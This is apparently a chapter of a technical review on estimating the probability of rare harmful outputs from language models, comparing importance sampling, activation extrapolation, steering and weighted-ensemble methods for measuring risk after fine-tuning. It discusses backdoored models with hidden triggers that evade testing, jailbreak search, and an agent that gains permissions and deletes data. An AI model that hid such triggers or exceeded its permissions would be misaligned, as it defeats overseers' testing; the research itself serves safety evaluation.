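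That improvement was real but small for attribution, which Wu and Hilton did not study. An estimate with a loss of 1.5 is off by more than a factor of three, and an error of three could change the outcome in the radiation example. A few severe underestimates can raise the average loss considerably, so an average of 1.5 doesn't mean that every estimate was off by the same amount. Losses would also be higher in a real investigation, because the researchers first adjusted each method's output to fit known probabilities.

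On average, ITGIS and MHIS both did better than the activation-based methods in the same test. ITGIS did better on the smallest model and MHIS on the two larger ones. Wu suggests that larger models are harder to approximate linearly and respond more to combinations of tokens, which only MHIS takes into account. Results also varied by prompt type, with MHIS ahead on hexadecimal strings and the letter template, and ITGIS far ahead on Spanish. An evaluator who doesn't know the true probabilities would find it hard to choose between the two methods in a new case.

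### Later results

Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison in 2026 but scored the raw estimates, without fitting them to known probabilities, and the ranking changed. For the rarest targets, ITGIS and MHIS often found no prompt that produced the token and returned zero. Overall, both performed worse than one of the activation-based methods they had outperformed in 2024, though Parulekar and Liu had also fixed a bug in that method's code.

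A zero estimate from importance sampling is harder to interpret than one from plain sampling. If 65,536 prompts drawn from the input distribution never produce the output, the 3/n rule gives a 95% upper bound of about 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ on its probability. Importance sampling draws prompts from a different distribution, so the rule doesn't apply. If ITGIS or MHIS finds nothing, the output may be extremely rare, or the search may have missed the prompts that produce it. These explanations lead to very different conclusions when the estimate is the baseline in a risk ratio.

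*Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in LLMs* (Cao, Betancourt et al.) presents a faster version of MHIS. The original method runs a forward and a backward pass through the model for every suggested prompt, even those the walk then rejects. The new version, Delayed-Acceptance MHIS, first applies a quick gradient-based test to the suggested token and runs the model only if the token passes. On the one-layer model, this cut the running time by 16.4% with similar accuracy, measured on 350 reference probabilities. Running times also fell on the two- and four-layer models.

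This saving improves precision only slightly. Statistical error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so spending the saved time on a longer walk would reduce it by about 9%. The estimate would still omit any route that the walk never finds.

Cao and colleagues also tested both the original and the faster version on GPT-2, a larger model that OpenAI released in 2019. The estimates were far from the reference values and tended to be too low. The researchers suspect that 2¹⁶ model calls are too few at probabilities near 10⁻⁹, because the walk rarely reaches the prompts that produce the rare output. They did not test this explanation, but the toy case shows how a poor proposal can give estimates that are correct on average but too low in most samples. GPT-2 is tiny by 2026 standards, so these results give little reason to expect either version to be accurate on a current chat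 model.

### When the method is suitable

Importance sampling over inputs needs a formula for the input distribution, because every weight contains D(x). The company with the toxic-gas recipe has logs of its users' prompts, but these don't give the probability of a prompt that nobody has sent yet. It could instead write a template, such as a question about cleaning with gaps for the product, the room and the kind of stain, and assign a probability to each word that can fill a gap. It could then calculate the weights, but the risk ratio would apply only to questions from that template. Wu suggests that future work could use a second language model to generate the prompts. Such a model assigns a probability to every text it can write, so it could supply D(x), although its prompts might still differ from those of real users.

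The evaluator also needs gradients, which in practice requires access to the model's weights. The company has the weights for both versions, but an outside investigator who can only send prompts and read the answers does not.

The method also needs a numerical score that rises as the model gets closer to the failure. For a single token, the logit works well. Of the three chlorine events that Jones and colleagues used, naming the key ingredient after a given start of a sentence is closest to the single-token case, particularly if the ingredient's name is one token. A complete recipe is much harder because the model has to pick hundreds of tokens in turn, and the gradient of one logit gives little information about the whole answer. Wu accepts that single-token events are unrealistic, since a developer worried about one token could block it. He points out that an event such as "writes buggy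 code" can also be defined formally, for example as GPT-4 answering yes when asked whether the code has bugs. But that definition brings back judge error and provides no gradient from the verdict to the prompt.

To estimate a risk ratio, the company would have to run the search separately on the old model and the fine-tuned one. Both runs have to use the same input distribution, but they can use different proposals because the weights correct for the proposal. The proposals probably should differ, since fine-tuning can create new triggers or remove old ones, and a proposal built for one model may miss inputs that trigger the behavior in the other.

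Importance sampling depends above all on a search that can find the triggers. MHIS suggests tokens using a method from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm that searches for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. Wu notes that any such search method can be turned into an importance sampler if the weights can be calculated, so better jailbreak searches could improve probability estimates. But if no search can trigger a failure, its estimated probability will usually be zero.

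The probability of an output can be easy to estimate even when the inputs that trigger it are practically impossible to find. Wu's example is a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any text into a string of 256 seemingly random bits. Nobody knows a feasible way to find an input that produces a chosen string, so importance sampling would return zero. But if the output is treated as random, each string has a probability of about 2⁻²⁵⁶. This estimate comes from knowing how the function behaves and requires no examples of the event.

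## Extrapolating from a model's activations

Suppose a chat model had a hidden trigger like the one in the SHA-256 example, and gave the toxic-gas recipe only when the SHA-256 hash of the prompt began with 100 zeros. No tester could search long enough to find such a prompt. But anyone who discovered the rule inside the model could immediately calculate the probability of triggering it as 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹.

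Hilton describes a less artificial case in his talk. A model works out the current year from the documents it receives, behaves well if the year is before 2032, and does something completely different otherwise. Testers could change the dates on some newspaper articles, but a capable model might detect that other details don't fit, such as the name of the president. Hilton suggests randomizing the details that testers can't get right, so that at least a few of the resulting prompts are convincing. Testers then don't have to find a convincing prompt if they can estimate the probability that a prompt triggers the behavior. Wu and Hilton add that the bad behavior must be defined strictly enough that a harmless model could not meet the definition by accident.

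Activation extrapolation aims to estimate the probability of a rare output from ordinary runs. It fits a distribution to a model's activations or logits on sampled prompts and uses the tail to calculate that probability. Wu and Hilton tested two versions alongside importance sampling, using the same small models, single-token events and loss.

### Fitting a bell curve

Their simpler method, Gaussian Logit Difference, records one number for each sampled prompt: the target token's logit minus the largest logit. This number is negative when another token wins and reaches zero when the target wins. The method calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of these differences, assumes that they follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), and estimates

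Pr[target wins] ≈ Pr[N(μ, σ²) ≥ 0].

If the mean difference is 5.6 standard deviations below zero, the estimate is about 10⁻⁸. A few thousand prompts are enough to measure μ and σ well, but they provide little evidence that the curve has the right shape that far out. If the true tail is 10% wider than the fitted one, the probability is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, or 17 times the estimate.

Wu and Hilton used a slightly different formula with four adjustable constants, which they fitted to the known probabilities of the targets. Even with this help, the method barely did better than the best constant guess. They intended it only as a simple baseline.

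### Quadratic Logit Decomposition

Their main method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), does not assume a bell curve. According to Hilton, it came out of an attempt to model the logits as Gaussian, which failed because the middle of the distribution was a poor guide to its tails. The useful part of that attempt turned out to be splitting the data into two pieces. QLD works as follows:

1. Draw n = 65,536 prompts from the input distribution, run the model on each and record the 512 final activations, which form a vector v.
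2. Whiten the vectors. This means subtracting the mean μ and changing coordinates so that every coordinate has variance 1 and no two are correlated. In symbols, u = A⁻¹(v − μ), where AAᵀ is the covariance matrix of the activations.
3. Find the shortest whitened vector for which the target token has the largest logit, and let d be its direction. If the whitened activations were Gaussian, this vector would be the most probable way for the model to produce the target.
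4. Split each whitened vector u into a part a that lies along d and a remainder b.
5. Combine every a with every b, including parts from different prompts, to make n² synthetic vectors.
6. Count the synthetic vectors for which the target has the largest logit, and divide by n².

With 65,536 prompts, step 5 creates about 4.3 billion combinations, as many as the real prompts that Wu and Hilton ran to get their reference probabilities. The program doesn't have to check each combination because, for any given b, the values along d that produce the target form a single interval. It can sort the a parts and look up how many fall inside that interval.

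Unlike importance sampling, QLD needs only a sample of prompts, not a formula for the probability of every prompt, so the company with the toxic-gas recipe could use its users' logged prompts. It could append the start of an incriminating sentence to each one and estimate how often the next token names the key ingredient. It could reuse the same activations for any number of target tokens. But like Wu and Hilton's other methods, QLD estimates the probability of only a single token chosen at temperature 0, so it can't give the probability of a complete recipe.

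### What recombination saves

Recombination helps when a rare output needs two unusual things at once. Suppose that a and b are independent numbers, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the target appears when a + b exceeds 7.94, which has a probability of 10⁻⁸. Among 10,000 prompts, the largest a and the largest b are each typically about 3.8, but they almost certainly come from different prompts, so counting would find nothing. QLD pairs every a with every b, including the two largest, whose sum is close to the threshold. The 10,000 prompts give 100 million pairs, and on average about one of them exceeds the threshold.

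The saving depends on how evenly the two parts contribute. Wu and Hilton work out how many samples QLD needs before it can consistently give an estimate above zero:

| How the parts contribute | Samples needed | At p = 10⁻⁸ | At p = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally (a + b must be large) | p^(−1/2) | 10,000 | about 32,000 |
| Unevenly (a + 2b must be large) | p^(−5/9) | about 28,000 | 100,000 |
| One part decides alone | p^(−1) | 100 million | 1 billion |

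In the last case, recombination adds nothing because all pairs that share the deciding part give the same result. The uneven case at 10⁻⁹ already requires more than the budget of 65,536 prompts. The choice of direction therefore matters. Part a is a single number while b has 511 dimensions, so for most directions b would almost entirely determine the result.

These figures also depend on a and b being independent. Whitening only makes them uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition. If prompts with an extreme a never have an extreme b, QLD creates combinations that no prompt produces, and its estimate is too high. If the extremes tend to occur together, the estimate is too low. Drawing more samples doesn't correct either error.

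### Scores in the 2024 test

The table shows average losses over the eight input distributions:

| Model | Best constant guess | Gaussian Logit Difference | QLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 2.49 | 2.36 | 1.70 |
| 2 layers | 2.59 | 2.50 | 2.09 |
| 4 layers | 2.62 | 2.48 | 2.16 |

QLD reduced the loss of the constant guess by 32% on the smallest model but by only 18% on the largest. Of the 24 combinations of model and input distribution, it beat both importance sampling methods only on Spanish text with the one-layer model. On hexadecimal strings with the four-layer model, its loss was barely lower than that of the constant guess (2.43 against 2.48).

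Wu and Hilton also ran QLD with many more samples. Its loss fell at first but leveled off above importance sampling's. An uneven split should matter less as the sample grows, so they attributed the remaining error to the independence assumption.

The published losses may make QLD look slightly worse than it is. Wu and Hilton found minor bugs in the code that chooses the direction, but did not expect them to have affected the results. Parulekar and Liu corrected an error in the same routine and report that QLD improved. Part of the plateau could come from poorly chosen directions, because the choice of direction affects how independent the two parts are.

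### Splitting in activation space

Parulekar and Liu's own method is Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS). It adapts the splitting method that Webb and colleagues had used on image classifiers. Let s be the target's logit minus the largest logit among the other tokens, so that the target wins when s reaches zero. For a series of rising thresholds L₁, L₂ and so on up to zero,

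Pr[s ≥ 0] = Pr[s ≥ L₁] × Pr[s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁] × … × Pr[s ≥ 0 | s ≥ Lₖ].

Each factor is large enough to estimate by counting. Splitting also relies on small changes to each sample, which are easy to make in an image. Text doesn't allow them, because one token can only be replaced by another. Parulekar and Liu avoid the problem by altering the activations instead of the prompt:

1. Fit a probability distribution, the prior, to the whitened activations of 65,536 sampled prompts.
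2. Start with 2,000 of these activation vectors and calculate s for each.
3. Set the threshold so that the top 40% pass, and multiply the running estimate by 0.4.
4. Discard the rest and copy the survivors at random until there are 2,000 vectors again.
5. Move each vector through 900 small random steps. Reject any step that falls below the threshold, and accept or reject the others by a rule that keeps the vectors distributed as the prior requires.
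6. Repeat from step 3 until the threshold reaches zero. In the last round, multiply by the share that actually passes.

An event with a probability of 10⁻⁸ takes about 20 rounds, since 0.4²⁰ is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸. The random steps use the gradient of the prior to move the vectors toward typical activations, while the rising thresholds move them toward the target.

The estimate depends largely on the prior. With ideal sampling, splitting gives estimates that are correct on average for the distribution it samples from, which here is the prior rather than the distribution of the model's real activations. Parulekar and Liu chose a Student-t distribution as their default prior, which resembles a bell curve but makes extreme values more common. In a test on the two-layer model with hexadecimal prompts, the estimates for 11 of 12 target tokens were at least 1,000 times too low under a Gaussian prior,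 compared with one of 12 under the default. The choice of prior mattered much less on two other input distributions.

GA-AMLS's default prior also assumes that all 512 whitened coordinates are independent. In the same hexadecimal test, a prior that let the coordinates take extreme values together removed the one remaining severe underestimate. Parulekar and Liu acknowledge this weakness but point out that an explicit prior is easier to examine and replace.

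### Which errors matter

In Parulekar and Liu's comparison, QLD tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest tokens. GA-AMLS was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from token to token. Which method scored better depended on the penalty for underestimates. The table gives average losses under two settings of an adjustable loss, which can be compared only within the same setting:

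| Model | Equal penalties: QLD | Equal penalties: GA-AMLS | Underestimates cost more: QLD | Underestimates cost more: GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 67 | 17 | 8 | 670 |
| 2 layers | 54 | 51 | 2,017 | about 20,500 |
| 4 layers | 47 | 28 | 857 | 4,547 |

Importance sampling, which gave many zero estimates, had much higher losses under either setting. GA-AMLS's advantage under equal penalties came mainly from the rarest tokens. QLD did better on the two larger models for tokens with probabilities above about 5 × 10⁻⁷.

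A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release may prefer a method that overestimates risk. But neither direction of error is safe when estimating a risk ratio, because an overestimated baseline makes a harmful change look less harmful. QLD's overestimates don't cancel in the ratio if it overestimates rarer events by a larger factor. Suppose p1 is 10⁻⁶ and QLD doubles it, while the baseline p0 is 10⁻⁸ and QLD makes it ten times too high. The estimated ratio is then 20 instead of 100.

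For GA-AMLS, the scatter of the errors is the greater worry. Parulekar and Liu ran both methods five times on each of 264 targets, including 24 picked because GA-AMLS had badly underestimated their probabilities. The standard deviation of GA-AMLS's errors across tokens ranged from 0.7 to 3.1 powers of ten (a factor of 5 to about 1,300), depending on the model and prompt type. For QLD it ranged from 0.6 to 1.8. Differences between repeated runs on the same token accounted for at most 1.2% of the total variance, so an evaluator who reran either method to check an estimate would see close agreement even if the estimate was wrong by a factor of 1,000.

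GA-AMLS is also slow. One estimate on the two-layer model took 408 seconds. QLD took 1.3 seconds once the activations were available, and the two importance sampling methods took 72 and 132 seconds. The company could wait that long for a few tokens, but the run time on a current chat model is unknown. Nobody has shown that either activation method works on models with more than four layers.

### The presumption of independence

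Given these results, the reasons to continue are mostly theoretical. QLD is a crude example of a wider approach, in which researchers calculate a probability from the structure of a network instead of generalizing from samples. When they can't work out how two quantities are related, they treat them as independent until they find a reason not to, which mathematicians call the presumption of independence. Wu's thesis gives the example of twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2. A number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If x and x + 2 are prime independently, there are about N/(ln N)² such pairs below N, which grows without limit as N increases. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes, but this argument is one reason mathematicians believe it.

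The Alignment Research Center applies the same reasoning to an AI catastrophe. Suppose a detector flags an action only if it is extreme in 20 particular ways at once, and researchers have found a separate feature inside the model that produces each one. If each feature is active on one prompt in 100, the estimated probability of a flagged action is (1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰, even though no sample would ever contain all 20 features together.

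Hilton goes further and conjectures that a method that reasons from the network's structure should be able to estimate any quantity at least as well as random sampling can. This conjecture is called the matching sampling principle. His intuition is that sampling is a blind search, and knowing the structure should never make a search worse.

Some evidence for the conjecture comes from networks much simpler than language models. Hilton reported early results on estimating the probability that all the outputs of a one-layer network with random weights and Gaussian inputs were switched on at once. His group's method built up a polynomial approximation instead of drawing samples, and its accuracy improved slightly faster with extra computation than sampling's did. *Estimating the Expected Output of Wide Random MLPs More Efficiently than Sampling* (2026), by Hilton, Wilson Wu and four colleagues,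 extends this work to multilayer perceptrons, which are simple networks that alternate matrix multiplications with a fixed nonlinear function. Parulekar and Liu summarize the method as tracking cumulants (numbers that describe the center, spread and shape of a distribution) through the layers. It can beat sampling, including on some rare events.

Random weights are the easy case because they contain no learned structure. Hilton says that a trained model has a great deal of structure, that a method would have to find and use all of it, and that his group has not shown the principle to hold for realistic transformers. He also qualifies the conjecture by saying that someone may have to point the structure out. For example, there may be no efficient way to discover a backdoor (a hidden rule that a particular trigger activates) from the weights alone.

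Assuming independence where it doesn't hold can also cause enormous errors. Wu estimates the number of valid Sudoku grids by starting with grids in which every 3 × 3 block is correct, then treating the row and column rules as independent. The result is about 15,000, while the true number is about 7 × 10²¹. In an example from the Alignment Research Center, the first layer of a neural network computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the second layer computes it again and checks whether the two answers match. The true probability of a match is 1. A method that models one layer at a time and can't predict the function's output treats the answers as two independent coin flips, and estimates 0.5.

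The center acknowledges that no method is likely to be accurate for every network, because the general problem is at least as hard as a class of problems that computer scientists believe have no fast solution. It hopes to find cruder estimates that would still be enough to tell a deceptive model from a benign one.

### Mechanisms missing from the sample

A more basic problem arises if the fine-tuning created a new mechanism, a part of the network's computation that detects some trigger and produces the misbehavior. Suppose the trigger appears in one prompt in a million, and without it both versions of the model produce the target token with probability 10⁻⁸. Then p0 is 10⁻⁸, p1 is about 10⁻⁶, and the risk ratio is about 101. A sample of 65,536 prompts has a 94% chance of not including the trigger. If it doesn't, the fine-tuned model's sampled activations reflect only its ordinary behavior,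 and a tail fitted to them would give about 10⁻⁸, the same as for the original model. The estimated ratio would be about 1, as when importance sampling misses a second route.

The old model lacks the new mechanism, so the baseline should exclude it, and in this example a good fit to the old model's activations would give the right p0. But the fit only estimates how often ordinary variation would reach the target if the tail continued smoothly, and it may not. The old model could have rare triggers of its own, which would make the estimate too low. If instead no prompt produces the target, the true baseline is zero, but a smooth distribution such as the GA-AMLS prior would still give the target some probability. Parulekar and Liu warn that their method can find extreme activations that no sequence of tokens produces. A fitted tail therefore avoids an infinite risk ratio, but the resulting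 finite ratio may depend more on the choice of curve than on the model.

The sample reveals more when the mechanism works gradually. In the earlier toy case, the output needs three trigger tokens that each appear with probability 0.01, so each trigger appears in about 655 of the 65,536 prompts. If each trigger raises the target's logit a little, the final activations show its effect, and a method like QLD can extrapolate from it. If the triggers have no effect on the final activations until all three are present, the sample will probably contain no sign of the mechanism.

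Earlier layers might still help. Hilton imagines a model in which three neurons each detect a different detail, and the bad behavior follows only if all three are active. A method that detected this structure could measure how often each neuron is active and multiply the rates, even if the three were never active together in its samples. QLD and GA-AMLS use only the final activations, so they can't do this. Finding the neurons is also difficult. The Alignment Research Center notes that tools that learn a model's features from ordinary samples may miss the ones that matter only in a catastrophe, because those features are nearly useless for describing typical behavior.

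An investigator has the prompt that caused the failure, which a tester before release lacks. The company could run that prompt through both versions of the model and look for the layer where their activations begin to differ. This might supply the hint that Hilton's principle allows for, and the company could then estimate how often the parts of the trigger occur in its users' prompts. Neither Wu and Hilton nor Parulekar and Liu tested anything like this, since their targets were randomly chosen tokens rather than failures with a known cause. A single prompt would also reveal only one way to trigger the failure, and the fine-tuning may have created others.

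## Estimating rare outputs for a fixed prompt

The company whose chatbot produced the toxic-gas recipe still has the prompt that elicited it. If the chatbot samples tokens at random, the company can hold that prompt x fixed and estimate the prompt's elicitation probability p(x) for each version of the model. All the randomness then comes from the sampling of tokens.

Fixing the prompt removes one obstacle. Importance sampling over prompts needs a formula for the probability of every prompt, and nobody has one for real traffic. For answers, the model supplies the formula. The probability of an answer y with T tokens is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to each token in turn:

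p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1}).

Long answers pose a new obstacle. An answer's importance weight is also a product, with one factor for each token, so small differences between the original model's token probabilities and the proposal's compound. Suppose the original model gives each token of a 200-token answer 1.1 times the probability that the proposal gives it. The answer's weight is then 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 190 million. If that answer appears in the sample and counts as a failure, it will dominate the estimate.

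### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell and colleagues first measured how much harmful behavior checking only one answer per query misses. When they sampled 10,000 random answers per query instead of taking one top-token answer, the share of queries with at least one harmful answer rose from 1.6% to 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 1.0% to 27.1% for Phi-4, and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five models. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B up to about 1,000 samples per query, but to more queries after that.

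Shares like these depend heavily on the judge. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a model that never gave a harmful answer would still have at least one flagged answer on 63% of the queries. Olmo-3-7B's share of 17.9% limits how large the judge's error can be. If the false positive rate were the same for every query, a rate above about 2 in 100,000 would have produced a higher share. But the rate could be higher for models that word their refusals differently, and the same judge did badly in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. The finding that harmful answers are rare but possible on many queries is probably right, though the exact percentages are less certain.

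### Sampling from a steered copy

To estimate p(x) with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues draw answers from an altered copy of the model. They use activation steering, which changes the copy's activations as it runs, to make harmful answers more common. They then count each harmful answer in proportion to its importance weight.

Two adjustments limit how large the weights get. At each token, the proposal mixes the copy's probabilities with the original model's, so it can produce any answer that the original can. After a set number of tokens, the proposal uses only the original model's probabilities, so later tokens don't change the weight. In the 200-token example, switching after 20 tokens would cut the weight from 190 million to about 7.

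The researchers use an automatic search for the steering strength, mixing share and handover point that bring the proposal closest to the ideal one, which would produce only harmful answers, in the same relative proportions as the original model. They run the search on a tenth of the queries and then apply the resulting settings to all of them.

The weights would vary more for models that write out their reasoning before answering, because the reasoning adds many tokens. Angell and colleagues did not test such models, but they give a formula that includes the reasoning in the weight. As a shortcut for problems like this, *Distribution Matching Evolutionary Algorithms for Rare Event Sampling* (2026) suggests counting only the probability of the part of the output that matters. An ordinary answer then keeps a reasonable weight even if the model reached it by an unusual line of reasoning.

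Steered estimates from 1,000 samples per query mostly agreed with counts from 10,000 plain samples. Angell and colleagues report that steering reduces the number of samples needed by a factor of 10 to 20. They could estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples, whereas 500 plain samples would contain no failures 95% of the time. They also tested two milder faults, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts), on 20 harmless queries each. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer fault.

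The comparison provides little evidence about events rarer than 10⁻⁴, because that is the smallest nonzero estimate 10,000 samples can give, and Angell and colleagues left out the queries for which plain sampling found no failures. A query with a true failure probability of 10⁻⁵ has about a one in ten chance of producing a failure and being included. If it is included, plain sampling estimates its probability at 10⁻⁴ or more. Their smallest published estimates are far lower, down to 5.0 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4 on one query, and have not been independently confirmed.

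Judge errors also affect this method differently than plain sampling. Suppose the true probability is 10⁻⁶, half of the proposal's answers are harmful, and the other half are the original model's usual refusals. Each harmful answer has a weight of about 2 × 10⁻⁶, but each refusal has a weight of about 2. If the judge wrongly flags a single refusal among 1,000 answers, the estimate rises to about 0.002, or 2,000 times the true value. With a false positive rate of one in 10,000, this happens in about 5% of runs. The other runs show no sign of the problem, but the average over many runs is as badly inflated as under plain sampling. Checking by hand is much easier, though, because the company would have about 500 flagged answers to read instead of the huge number of false alarms that plain sampling produces, and it could start with the few that have large weights.

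### Ratios for a single wording

Angell and colleagues used their faster estimates to compare each query with its 25 rewordings, and the probabilities often differed by several orders of magnitude. The query with an estimated probability of 5.0 × 10⁻¹² rose to 1.5 × 10⁻³ in its worst rewording. Plain sampling supports the higher probabilities in these comparisons. On a subset of 100 queries with 100 answers each, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 11% of the original queries and 61% of their worst rewordings. For Phi-4, the shares were 5% and 31%.

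A risk ratio measured on one wording can therefore be correct for that wording but useless for estimating the risk across all wordings of the same question. In the earlier example, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability was 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ for the original query and 0.28 for its worst rewording. If users chose equally among all 26 versions, the average probability would be at least 0.28 / 26, or about 0.011. If fine-tuning made the original wording ten times riskier and changed nothing else, the risk ratio would be 10 for that wording but about 1.000004 over all 26.

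Choosing the wording that caused the incident adds a bias, because failures tend to come from the prompts on which the new model is worst. Suppose users ask for the same thing in two equally common ways:

| Wording | Old model | New model | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ | 100 |
| B | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 |
| Both together | about 5 × 10⁻⁵ | about 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 |

The fine-tuning only moved the risk from one wording to the other, but 99% of the new model's failures come from wording A, so a company that investigates the incident prompt will nearly always find a ratio of 100. That ratio fairly describes how the change affected this user's prompt. To find out whether the change made the product riskier, the company should collect a range of plausible wordings before running either model, estimate p(x) for each wording under both models, and divide the new model's average by the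 old model's. This requires many more estimates, so the compute each one takes matters a good deal.

### Training the proposal

Yang and colleagues point out that the steering method needs examples of the behavior to build the steering and harmful samples to tune the proposal. For a very rare event, there may be none. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, trains a copy of the model to produce the event more often and uses that copy as the proposal. Training changes the copy's parameters, so it can alter the copy's behavior more flexibly than steering can.

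Making the event common is only half of the job. Let r be the share of the proposal's answers that are failures, and let v be the variance of those failures' importance weights divided by the square of their average. Yang and colleagues' formula for the variance of an estimate from N samples then gives

relative standard error = √((1 − r + v) / (N r)).

If all the failures have the same weight, v is zero and the formula reduces to the one from the toy case with three triggers. With 128 samples, half of them failures, the error is 9%. If v is 100, the error is 125% with the same number of failures. A good proposal should therefore make every way of failing more common by about the same factor.

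Yang and colleagues train the copy with a search signal that rewards changes that bring it closer to producing the event, and a penalty that grows as its token probabilities move away from the original's. If the penalty is too weak, the copy mostly produces the event in a few easy ways and rarely in others, so most estimates are too low. If the penalty is too strong, the event stays rare. The program adjusts the penalty during training according to how even the observed weights are, measured by their effective sample size. However, an even spread of weights doesn't guarantee that the copy covers ways of producing the event that haven't appeared in its samples.

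A yes-or-no rule, separate from the search signal, still decides which answers count as failures. The signal has to change smoothly with the copy's token probabilities, but it can be much less precise than the rule. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes data. A signal that rewards the delete command would also favor attempts that lack the permissions, which wastes some samples but does not bias the estimate. A signal that gives some real failures low scores is more harmful, because the copy may then almost never produce them.

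They tested the method on 319 events with two models, GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and a Gemma-2 model with 2.6 billion. Most events required a chosen token to appear somewhere in an answer of 10, 30 or 50 tokens, with a probability as low as 10⁻⁹. These events are artificial, but researchers can calculate their probabilities accurately from the model's next-token probabilities. The other events required three tokens in one answer or a profanity score above a cut-off.

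For GPT-2 events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, 128 samples from the trained copy gave an average 95th-percentile error of 1.17 orders of magnitude, so for a typical event, 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 15 of the truth. If the company's baseline were wrong by a factor of 15, its risk ratio would be wrong by the same factor, even if p1 were exact. More samples reduce the error, but Yang and colleagues' averaged comparisons don't cover errors below a factor of about three, because checking tighter targets would have required more plain sampling than they could run.

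The savings depend strongly on how rare and how simple the event is. This table shows the number of samples needed on GPT-2 Small, with 10-token answers, for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true probability. The last column also accounts for training the copy.

| Event | Probability | Plain samples | Samples from the trained copy | Reduction in total computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
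| One token (average of ten events) | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 87 million | 349 | about 1,750 times |
| Three tokens in a set order | 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times |
| Three tokens in any order | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 times |
| Three common tokens in a set order | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 1,156 | 96 | none: about 59 times more |

For single-token events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, the reduction stayed above 800-fold at all three answer lengths and at every accuracy level that Yang and colleagues plotted. The standard in the table is lenient, though, because plain sampling meets it with enough samples to expect about three failures, which gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

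The results for three-token events suggest that complete recipes may be hard to estimate. The two rarer three-token events in the table are more common than the single-token events, yet the copy needed more samples to estimate them. The any-order version was harder because the copy had to cover every order. Results were also weaker on the larger model, where single-token estimates needed about 1,445 samples instead of 349. A working recipe can take a vast number of forms, and nobody has shown that a search signal for working recipes would cover them all.

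Training a proposal makes sense mainly for the baseline, since the old model is much less likely to give the recipe. If the fine-tuned model gives it once in 400 runs, the company should estimate that probability by counting how often the recipe appears. Yang and colleagues train each proposal for one prompt and one event, so the company might have to train 26 copies to cover 26 wordings.

### Moving effort between partial answers

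Both methods so far depend on an altered model, which might miss some of the ways the original model can fail. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) instead draws every token from the original model, using a technique that Huber and Kim introduced for physical simulations in 1996. The technique pauses the answers at several checkpoints and uses more of the remaining compute on those that seem likely to end in failure.

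The method begins with N empty answers to the same prompt, each with a weight of 1/N. Between one checkpoint and the next, it does the following:

1. Propagation: continue each partial answer to the next checkpoint with tokens from the original model. The weights stay the same.
2. Binning: sort the partial answers into bins, so that answers with a similar chance of ending in failure are together.
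3. Resampling: give each occupied bin about the same number of places. Fill a bin's places by drawing from its partial answers at random, in proportion to their weights and with repeats allowed. Share the bin's total weight equally among the places.

When the answers are complete, the estimate is the total weight of the failures.

Suppose there are 100 partial answers with a weight of 0.01 each, and two of them look suspicious. Resampling draws 50 answers from the ordinary bin and 50 from the suspicious bin. The 50 ordinary answers each have a weight of 0.98 / 50 = 0.0196, and the 50 copies of the suspicious ones each have a weight of 0.02 / 50 = 0.0004. Each copy is then continued differently. If five of them end in failure and no ordinary answer does, the estimated probability of failure is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002. At that probability, 100 plain samples would contain no failures about 82% of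 the time.

The estimate is unbiased because resampling leaves each partial answer's expected weight unchanged. Let a bin have a total weight of W and n places. A partial answer with weight w fills each place with probability w / W, and a filled place carries a weight of W / n. Its expected weight after resampling is

n × (w / W) × (W / n) = w.

Propagation doesn't introduce bias either, because the new tokens come from the original model. The expected total weight of the failures therefore still equals the true probability after any number of checkpoints. This is true for any way of sorting the answers into bins, so a bad choice of bins can't bias the estimate.

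But bad bins can make the estimate imprecise. Liu and colleagues show that for large N the variance is a sum of two kinds of terms. One measures how much a partial answer's chance of failure can still change before the next checkpoint. The other measures how much that chance differs among answers in the same bin, and it would be zero with perfect sorting. The program can sort answers using either a score for the text so far or the model's internal activations, which may indicate early whether the finished answer will be safe. If nothing predicts a failure until the last few words, the program has no basis for choosing which answers to copy, and the method offers little or no advantage over plain sampling.

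GA-AMLS, the splitting method from the previous section, also breaks a rare event into more common steps. But it alters activations and can reach states that no text produces, whereas a weighted ensemble contains only text that the model wrote. And because the weights always add up to 1, one unlucky sample can't produce an absurdly large estimate, as it can with importance weights. The main statistical drawback is that many of the final answers share a beginning, so 50 failures that continue from the same partial answer are much weaker evidence than 50 independent ones. The company should repeat the whole procedure several times to see how much the estimates vary.

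Liu and colleagues report that the method gave more efficient and reliable estimates than plain sampling on safety-related tasks, with both small and large models. To show why the method is needed, they give the example of an event with a probability of about 10⁻⁵, which might take a million answers to estimate by plain sampling. Such an event is much more common than Yang and colleagues' rarest events.

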